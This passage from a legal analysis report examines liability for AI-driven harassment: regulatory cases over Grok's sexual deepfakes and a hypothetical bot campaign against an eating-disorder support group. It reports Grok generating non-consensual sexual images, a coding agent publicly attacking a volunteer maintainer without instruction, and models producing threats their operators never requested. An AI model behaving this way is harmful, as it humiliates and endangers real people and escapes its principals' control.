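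### Are the users to blame?

X's main defence is that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a warning from the company's Safety account that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X also said it removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

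The users do deserve blame, because they chose the photographs and typed the requests, and nobody tricked them into it. Punishing them could also deter others, especially when the request is public and the account is easy to trace.

But the comparison with uploading is weak. Someone who uploads an abusive image must already have it or know how to make it, whereas Grok made the image and published it from the company's own account. Musk's statement was also narrower than the complaints, many of which concerned bikinis, transparent clothing and sexual poses.

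The attack on Stancil supports a stronger reply. Grok had refused the kind of request that users made on 8 July until the company's software changed, so malicious users alone can't explain why it complied. Disabling the chatbot also stopped everyone at once, whereas finding and suspending each user would have taken much longer.

Vergnolle, who has studied how EU law applies to Grok, argues that the company behind Grok removed safeguards or never built them because it put speed, edginess and market value first. She cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's team for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate gives Grok 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

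The small safety team makes the defence less convincing, because the company could foresee that some of its many users would try to humiliate people. Users had already done this with Tay in 2016. By January 2026 xAI also had its own experience from July 2025, when Musk complained that users could manipulate Grok too easily. The team's size doesn't prove that the company wanted the abuse, and other staff may have worked on safety too.

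The user who prompts the abuse and the company that runs the chatbot can both be responsible, just as a letter writer and a newspaper can both be responsible when the newspaper prints a libellous letter. The company's share of the responsibility grows the longer it knows about the abuse and leaves the feature running.

### Where the investigations and lawsuits stand

As of early December 2026, the main regulatory cases in the EU and the UK are still open. They mostly concern the images.

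#### The European Union

The EU's case depends on what X did before it added Grok to the platform. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced the investigation on 26 January. The investigation covers the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before deploying Grok's functions.

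Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could avoid assessing its most dangerous feature by treating it as a separate product. The Commission had not decided when she wrote on 3 December, and she notes that the US government is pressing it to enforce the law less strictly.

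An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Grok is a general chatbot, so the most relevant part is probably the ban on selling a system without reasonable safety measures against such images, described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule more than enforcement of the existing ones.

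National authorities have their own cases. Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he didn't attend. Ireland's data protection regulator is investigating X. By early March, the Irish police had 244 investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

#### The United Kingdom

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. In February and March, it tested X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert.

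On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, but X fixed this, and the fault wasn't directly related to Grok. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), published by Ofcom, says that Ofcom is still gathering evidence and will issue a provisional decision if it has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

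Ofcom's investigation covers Grok on X because users share the images there with other people. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok service, since the Act generally doesn't cover what a chatbot creates for one user. Whether the investigation covers a picture can therefore depend on where someone made it. That month, the UK's data protection regulator opened a broader investigation into X and xAI, including how they developed Grok.

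British law also applies to the users. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, and since 6 February it has been illegal to create or ask for one, even if AI generates it. In June the Labour MP Jess Asato sued Grok's developer for misuse of private information over fake sexualised images of her.

#### The United States

In the United States, state officials and private plaintiffs have brought most of the publicly known actions over the images. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and on 23 January 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. The city of Baltimore sued in March under consumer protection rules.

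St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California, saying that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They want damages and an order to stop Grok from producing such images. The order would also protect people the user never targeted.

Plaintiffs have also challenged how the company built Grok. One complaint alleges that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and a lawsuit reported in September alleges that it trained the model on child sexual abuse material. In December, Vergnolle still described these as claims and accusations.

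## Who is legally responsible?

When a chatbot harasses people through a social media account, its operator is the most clearly responsible, because they chose the targets and started the program. US law mostly protects platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts, while EU and UK law can require them to remove illegal abuse. The developer's liability is the least settled, since courts have only begun to decide when a company is liable for what its model writes.

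No court seems to have ruled on a case like the support-group example, so this section applies general rules as of early December 2026. The result would depend on where the operator, the companies and Maya were.

### Stalking under US federal law

Section 2261A of Title 18 of the US Code, the federal stalking statute, covers online abuse as well as physical pursuit. Prosecutors would have to prove four things about the operator:

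- He intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes.
- He used the mail, an online service or another means of interstate or foreign communication.
- He engaged in a course of conduct, which a related section defines as two or more acts that show a continuing purpose.
- His conduct put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or it caused, attempted to cause or "would be reasonably expected to cause" substantial emotional distress.

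The instruction to demean the group's members would be strong evidence of intent to harass, and a social media platform is an online service. A defence lawyer might argue that the operator acted only once, when he started the program. But the operator also set up 40 accounts and kept the program running, and a court could treat each message as his act because his software sent it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that Maya suffered distress, only that the conduct was likely to cause it. Daily remarks about food to someone in treatment for an eating disorder would probably qualify.

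The maximum prison sentence is normally five years per count, and higher if the victim suffers serious injury or dies. It rises by another five years if the victim is under 18, with exceptions for some offenders who are young or close to the victim's age.

The First Amendment protects many cruel remarks, so some courts read the statute narrowly. In *United States v. Yung* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a person intends to harass only if he means to distress the victim by threatening, intimidating or doing something similar. The operator's lawyers could argue that sarcastic messages about lunch don't meet that test, however many the operator sends. Prosecutors could answer that using 40 accounts to pursue a sick person through a support group is intimidating, even if each message is mild.

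#### The Belford indictment

In a pending case, federal prosecutors are applying the statute to material made with AI. On 3 June 2026, a federal grand jury indicted Anthony Belford, a 21-year-old from New York, on one count of cyberstalking. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026), he used fake accounts against a college student in Georgia between January and March 2025. He allegedly posed as the student to send racist messages to campus groups, posted AI-generated nude images, and used an online forum to direct people in the student's community to the false material. He is presumed innocent.

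The statute does not depend on how someone made the abusive material. Prosecutors have to prove what Belford intended and did, but they do not have to explain how an image generator works. The same should apply to insults written by a language model. Florence's nine-year sentence also rested mainly on this statute, although chatbots were a small part of his conduct. But Belford allegedly chose what to do to his victims, and Florence admitted doing so, so neither case settles who is responsible when software chooses the words.

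### Threats the operator never read

If the operator asks only for mockery and the model sends Maya a death threat, prosecutors must also meet a requirement from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court considered what a speaker must know about his own threats.

Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Each time she blocked him, he made a new account. Some messages were ordinary greetings, some suggested that he was watching her, and some told her to die. Colorado's courts convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside, holding that the state also had to prove he had some awareness of how threatening they were.

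The Court settled on a recklessness standard. Prosecutors must show that a speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would take his words as threatening violence, but not that he wanted to threaten anyone. The majority reasoned that people might keep lawful opinions to themselves if they could go to prison for an innocent misunderstanding, but that a higher standard would make real threats too hard to prosecute.

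Five justices endorsed this recklessness standard for threats in general. As the legal blog Popehat explains in *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch accepted it in this case because the case involved repeated unwelcome contact. The support-group campaign also involves such contact, so the reasoning of seven of the nine justices would support using the standard against the operator.

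The recklessness standard is harder to apply here because the operator never read the threat. He was not reckless if it never occurred to him that the model might threaten someone, even if it should have. The experiments by Padhi and colleagues show that the risk is real, but not that this operator knew about it. A jury would need evidence that he did, such as earlier threats in his files or a target's reply that he had opened.

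His state of mind can also change while the program runs. Suppose that on Wednesday he reads a message in which Maya begs an account to stop threatening her, and he leaves the program on. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case over the threats sent on Thursday than over those sent on Tuesday.

Refusing to look at a chatbot's output is a poor defence for its operator, because US courts generally treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if he knew it. An operator who avoids the files because he suspects what they contain is already aware of the risk.

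This difficulty mainly affects charges based on the wording of a particular message. For stalking, prosecutors have to prove what he intended by the campaign as a whole, and his standing instructions show his intent even if he never read the resulting messages.

#### Can the agent be the one who acted?

An operator might blame the AI agent for harassment. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, addressed a similar point under the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt, a technology policy blog, the court ruled that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" that the law restricts. Techdirt adds that it is hard to tell which person.

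The ruling concerns hacking, so it applies to harassment only by analogy. In the support-group example, investigators could easily determine who was responsible once they had identified the operator. Responsibility is harder to assign in the matplotlib incident. If the agent's operator told the truth about not ordering or expecting the attack on Shambaugh, no one involved had the intent that the stalking statute requires.

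### Civil claims and California's AB 316

A target can also sue the operator for damages. Most US states recognise a claim for intentionally or recklessly causing severe emotional distress through outrageous conduct, and a false factual statement may support a defamation claim. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but Maya first has to find out who the operator is. She can usually sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to disclose account records. This costs money and may lead only to a false name.

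California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue, and it doesn't apply to criminal cases. The plaintiff still needs an existing claim, such as negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute causation and argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

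A lawsuit over the matplotlib incident would probably depend on whether the operator could have foreseen the attack. In California, the operator couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but could argue that nobody would expect a coding assistant to attack a volunteer. Shambaugh could point to the agent's combative personality file, its instruction to blog and the lack of review before publication. He would still have to show harm that the court compensates, since many courts limit negligence claims for distress alone.

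### The operator under UK law

British law deals more easily with an operator who doesn't read his chatbot's output. In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows "or ought to know" that it does. The test is whether a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct amounted to harassment. Someone who has told software to demean 400 ill people every day could hardly persuade a court that a reasonable person would not consider this harassment.

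The Act's opening section, *Prohibition of harassment*, may also cover an operator who sends only one insult to each member of the group. Harassment of a single person requires conduct on at least two occasions. But a separate rule for harassment of two or more people requires only one occasion for each of them, if the purpose is to make somebody do something they don't have to do, or stop doing something they are entitled to do. An operator could therefore break the law by sending each member one message to drive them out of the group, but might not if the aim was only to hurt them.

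Harassment is a crime under the Act, and section 3 also lets victims sue over an actual or expected breach. They can seek damages, including for anxiety, and an injunction ordering the operator to stop.

#### Threats, lies and self-harm

The *Online Safety Act 2023* added more specific offences, which have been in force since 31 January 2024. For threats and false messages, a person who "causes" a communication to be sent is a sender under the Act, whoever created the content. An operator therefore still counts as a sender when a model writes the message and a program sends it.

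The two offences require different states of mind. For a threat of death or serious harm, it is enough that the sender is reckless about whether someone will fear that the threat is real. For a false message, the sender must know that the information is false and intend it to cause non-trivial harm. An operator who never reads the messages may not be guilty of the false-message offence, even if the model invents a harmful lie about Maya's sister, because he doesn't know what the lie is. If he told the model to invent lies, prosecutors could argue that he knew enough.

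The offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm could be especially relevant to the support group. The operator must intend to encourage it, but he doesn't need to have a particular person in mind, and nobody has to come to harm. Serious self-harm includes a series of acts or omissions that together cause grievous injury. Urging members to stop eating could therefore qualify, but mocking their meals would qualify only if the operator meant it to encourage serious self-harm. The maximum sentence is five years.

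Sections 135 and 136 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will replace the 2023 self-harm offence, but the government had not brought them into force as of the latest available version of the Act, so the 2023 offence still applies. The new wording also covers an act that could not have encouraged self-harm but would have done so if the facts had been as the offender believed. That might matter if he sent the messages to accounts that turned out to belong to other bots.

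Laura Higson-Bliss, a law lecturer at Keele University, argues that the new offences for threats and false messages won't overcome many of the problems with the older laws they replaced. These offences apply to acts outside the UK only if the person responsible habitually lives in England, Wales or Northern Ireland. For the offence of encouraging self-harm, the person must habitually live somewhere in the UK. These laws may therefore not cover an operator who lives and works in another country, even if every member of the group is British.

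### When must a platform act in the United States?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason American lawsuits over abusive posts usually fail. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Reason, a libertarian magazine, gives the example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the person who wrote it is responsible and Meta is not.

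The platform would probably have the same protection if Maya sued it, because the operator supplied the messages, even though he used a model to generate them. Courts have generally applied the protection even when a platform knew about a harmful post and left it up, so her reports might not help her case. Section 230 doesn't protect the operator from liability for his own messages, and it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

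A platform has less protection under Section 230 when its own AI helps write the content. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes how a federal judge in California ruled on 24 March 2026 on two lawsuits against Meta over advertisements for Chinese stock scams. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 defeated their claim. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's generative AI had helped build and polish the advertisements. The judge did not apply Section 230 and let that case continue, though the plaintiffs later lost.

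The distinction could matter in harassment cases. A platform that recommends an insult to more people is probably still protected, but one that offers a tool to make the insult harsher may not be. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge in *Bouck* assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by suing over how a platform works instead of what its users say. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* describes two examples. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable over allegedly addictive features that harmed a child's mental health. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to pursue similar claims about Instagram.

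Maya could try the same approach by arguing that a safe platform wouldn't let one person run 40 unlabelled bots. But her injury would come from what the bots wrote, so her case would look more like an ordinary complaint about users' posts. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while allowing scam apps. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claim but let the plaintiffs revise their complaint.

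On 10 August the Ninth Circuit also weakened the protection by ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt argues that this removes the law's main benefit, which was to end weak cases before they became expensive. The ruling could give someone like Maya more bargaining power, though she would still lose in the end if the defence applied.

#### The Take It Down Act

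Congress has required platforms to remove one kind of abuse, intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to share, or threaten to share, such images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove the images and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can report a platform that doesn't comply to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

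The student in the Belford case could use the Act to get images removed today, although the alleged posts predate it. The Act doesn't cover insults. If the operator sent Maya a fake nude picture, she could demand its removal within two days, but the 35 messages a week about her illness could stay up. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that holds sexual conversations in a victim's name, unless the chatbot also shares an image.

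### When must a platform act in the EU?

The Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for a user's illegal post only if the platform does not know about the post or acts promptly once it does. Anyone can send a notice about a post, and the platform counts as knowing if it can tell from the notice, without a detailed legal analysis, that the post is illegal. The platform must tell the person who sent the notice what it decided and how to challenge the decision, and it must give reasons to a user whose post it removes. It does not have to monitor everything its users write.

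Whether a post is illegal depends mostly on national law. A notice reporting a single joke about lunch would probably fail, while one listing 40 accounts and 35 messages a week would give the platform more reason to consider the posts unlawful harassment.

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women also makes national rules more alike by requiring member states to criminalise serious forms of online harassment by June 2027. One of these involves insulting someone publicly "together with other persons" in a way likely to cause serious psychological harm. One operator with 40 accounts may not meet this definition because he acts alone, even though the target sees what looks like a group attack. The directive also has an offence covering repeated threats, which one person can commit alone.

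Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have a wider duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which arise from how their service works or how people use it. These risks include harm to users' mental well-being, and platforms must consider fake accounts and automated use. A regulator could therefore object to weak bot detection without proving that each of Maya's messages was illegal. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Targets don't receive this money, but they can seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach.

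The Commission's open investigation of X over Grok may clarify how much this duty requires of a platform for its AI features, though not necessarily for other people's bots.

### When must a platform act in the UK?

The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including criminal harassment, and to take that content down quickly once they know about it. Under Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance*, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the offender's state of mind, and no grounds to infer a defence.

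Part 11 of the Act closes a loophole that could have arisen because bots have no state of mind in the legal sense. For content from a bot, the platform has to consider the mental state of the person who controls the bot or, if it doesn't know who that is, the person it can assume controls it. When 40 accounts insult the same patients every day, the platform can infer that someone intended the insults.

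The duty depends on the platform's size and what information it can reasonably obtain. X can compare accounts across its whole service, but a small forum run by volunteers may see only a few unpleasant posts. If the platform fails in this duty, Ofcom can investigate and fine it, but doesn't settle individual complaints or award damages to the target.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that AI content users share on social media falls under the same rules as content written by people. Ofcom has taken a similar view of sites where users create chatbots for others, so a character that imitates a classmate may count as user content even if its creator never wrote the offending sentence.

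### Can the target sue the developer?

#### Whose words does a model produce?

A developer could argue that Section 230 protects it because its model recombines information from other people. It could also argue that the model was only a tool because the operator asked for the abuse. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds that generative AI is valuable because it produces new text, and that the "remix" argument should fail when the false information did not exist before the model wrote it.

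Chris Cox, one of the two politicians who wrote Section 230, also thinks it doesn't cover generative AI, according to Reason. His view carries some weight but doesn't bind judges. The law's wording supports him, because it protects a company only from liability for information that another party provided, and anyone responsible "in part" for creating content counts as its provider. When the model composes a remark about Maya's sister, the remark is at least partly the model's work.

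Developers have not argued for Section 230 protection as hard as one might expect. Character.AI, a persona site facing lawsuits over harm to its users, did not rely on it, and one expert told Fortune (2025) that this suggests companies doubt the defence would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests instead that a company that can win on other grounds has little reason to risk a damaging ruling. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230.

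Courts seem to be moving against the developers. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots. In a July summary, the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson more cautiously describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the first stage of a case.

A court in Munich took a similar view of AI text under German law when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that its AI search summaries had made about two publishers, Techdirt reports. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made statements that didn't appear in the linked sources. The ruling is most relevant to companies that publish their own chatbot's answers, as X does with Grok. It is less relevant to the support-group example, where the developer only gives the text to the operator, who then decides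 to send it.

#### Negligence

If Section 230 doesn't protect the developer, Maya still has to prove her case. To prove negligence, she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury.

Duty is the difficult part of the victim's claim, because she isn't a customer and a third person committed the abuse. OpenAI is using this kind of defence in Florida, where a woman has sued it over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

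This defence is more convincing for one ambiguous conversation than for the thousands of openly abusive requests in the support-group campaign. The developer could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable if its automatic checks had flagged his account for weeks, or if Maya had sent it copies of the messages. A developer that keeps no records might be harder to sue, which gives companies a reason to monitor less. But a court could find that failing to monitor was itself unreasonable.

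The developer of an open-weight model has a much better defence if the operator ran a copy at home, where the developer could not monitor it. Maya could argue that the developer should have trained the model more carefully before releasing it, but the operator could have removed that training.

#### Defective products

Plaintiffs have had more success when they describe a chatbot as a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, took his own life. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that plaintiffs who sue over the design instead of the speech can avoid Section 230 and the First Amendment. They can also rely on the standards of care that apply to manufacturers.

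In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether its chatbot was defective. Stan reports that Florida has since sued OpenAI.

These cases would help Maya only partly. The teenager was using the product, but Maya never used the model that wrote the insults. American law often lets bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, sue over a defective product. Her case differs from the pedestrian's because the model did what its user asked, whereas the brakes failed. She would have to persuade a court that a model is defective if it readily writes personal abuse, and that a safer design wouldn't have made it much less useful.

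An app maker that runs the connecting software on its own servers could face similar claims. AB 316 would stop either company from using the AI's autonomy as a defense in a California court.

A revised EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. The injuries covered include medically recognised psychological harm, so a diagnosed condition could count, but ordinary distress would not.

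#### The gap in UK regulation

The Online Safety Act doesn't yet cover every chatbot. According to Ofcom, a service falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, and the chatbot doesn't search several websites or databases and can't generate pornography. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), written by two government ministers, admits that the Act applies unevenly to generative AI.

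On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred the milder option of extending Ofcom's regulation. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers impose duties on AI services concerning illegal content and the use of those services to commit or assist priority offences, a set of serious crimes that includes harassment.

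This power is in force, but it imposes no duties until ministers make regulations. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use it (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposals cover tools that act on a user's behalf, so they could extend to agents. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to present regulations to Parliament later that year.

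The Crime and Policing Act defines an AI service as an internet service, so an open-weight model running on the operator's own computer doesn't appear to be one.

### Must anyone tell Maya that she is talking to a chatbot?

EU law usually requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, but the duty may fall on the person least likely to obey it. Article 50 of the AI Act places it on the provider, who must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

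The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The company that trained the model may supply only one component of that system, so an operator who builds a connected chatbot for his own use could be its provider. A harasser who uses one to pose as 40 fellow patients won't add a label.

Deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority, have narrower disclosure duties. They must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video, and some AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Neither duty covers an insult in a private message. The Act also exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. This exemption probably covers a man pursuing a private grudge, but it doesn't cover a company that harasses a critic.

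The EU also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, though it gave systems already on the market extra time to comply. These marks may help with images, but they are much less reliable in short text, such as a two-sentence insult, and an operator can remove some kinds by rewording or retyping the text.

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The disclosure duty is useful against careless companies but does little against an operator who is already hiding his identity. It could also give a regulator grounds to act without deciding whether the messages were abusive.

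### Who should bear more of the burden?

Some people would hold the operator almost entirely responsible, since he is the only one who meant to hurt anybody. This is how responsibility is usually assigned when someone uses a tool to cause harm, and it doesn't give companies a reason to read private conversations or refuse harmless requests. But the operator may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, so Maya might have a valid claim and still be unable to find him or collect damages.

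Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that US courts should hold chatbot developers accountable for the harm. Developers earn money from the requests and can correct their models. The strongest objection is that a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused an insult its chatbot wrote might also refuse harmless customers such as novelists, while harassers could switch to models on their own computers.

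The case for placing more legal responsibility on platforms is that they can act no matter which model the operator used, and the target can show them what she received. However, a platform that fears lawsuits may remove lawful posts, including a victim's angry replies, whenever someone complains, and the abuser can file complaints too.

Regulation may avoid some of that pressure, but it may not work. At a November hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties began. This is discouraging for platform duties, although nine months is a short time and the report wasn't about automated harassment.

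A reasonable division of liability would depend on what each party knew and could do. The operator should be liable from the first message, because he knows the campaign's purpose. The developer of a hosted model should share liability if it kept supplying text after its own records or a specific complaint revealed the campaign. The platform should have to act once the targets show it the pattern, but it should not have to guess the meaning of every sarcastic remark.

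This division leaves a gap when an anonymous operator uses an open-weight model. The platform is then the only party that Maya can identify and that can still stop the messages, but in the United States it is also the party the law protects most.

### Duties and remedies

The table lists the main rules for the support-group example. A platform that runs its own chatbot may also have a developer's duties, and Section 230 may not protect it from liability for what the chatbot writes.

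| Party | Duty | Knowledge required | Remedy for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, United States | Not to stalk, harass or threaten people online | Intent to harass or intimidate for stalking. At least recklessness for threats. | A report to the police or FBI, or a lawsuit for damages if she can identify him |
| Operator, England and Wales | Not to harass people, send serious threats or encourage serious self-harm | For harassment, it is enough that he ought to have known. Recklessness for threats. Intent for self-harm. | A report to the police, or a civil claim for damages and an injunction |
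| Operator, EU | To follow national criminal law. To disclose the AI if he counts as the system's provider, and deepfakes if he is a professional deployer. | Varies between countries for harassment. None for disclosure. | A report to the police or a complaint to the national AI regulator |
| Platform, United States | No general duty to remove insults. To remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. | A valid request from the person shown | Removal of the images and a complaint to the FTC. Lawsuits over insults usually fail. |
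| Platform, EU | To act on illegal posts. The largest platforms must also reduce systemic risks. | For a post, actual knowledge, which a clear notice can provide. None for the risk duty. | A notice, an appeal, a complaint to a regulator, and possibly compensation |
| Platform, UK | To assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly | Reasonable grounds to infer an offence, based on the state of mind of the bot's assumed controller | A report to the platform. Ofcom can fine it but doesn't compensate her. |
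| Developer or hosting app maker, United States | Possibly to take reasonable care and avoid a defective design | Foreseeable harm for negligence. Product liability varies by state. | A lawsuit for damages, largely untested for people who never used the model |
| Developer, EU | To make chatbots it provides identify themselves and to mark AI output. Not to sell defective software. | None | A complaint to a regulator, or compensation for a medically recognised injury caused by a defect |
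| Developer, UK | None yet under the Online Safety Act for many standalone models | Depends on regulations planned for 2027 | No remedy under that Act yet, though an ordinary negligence claim is possible |
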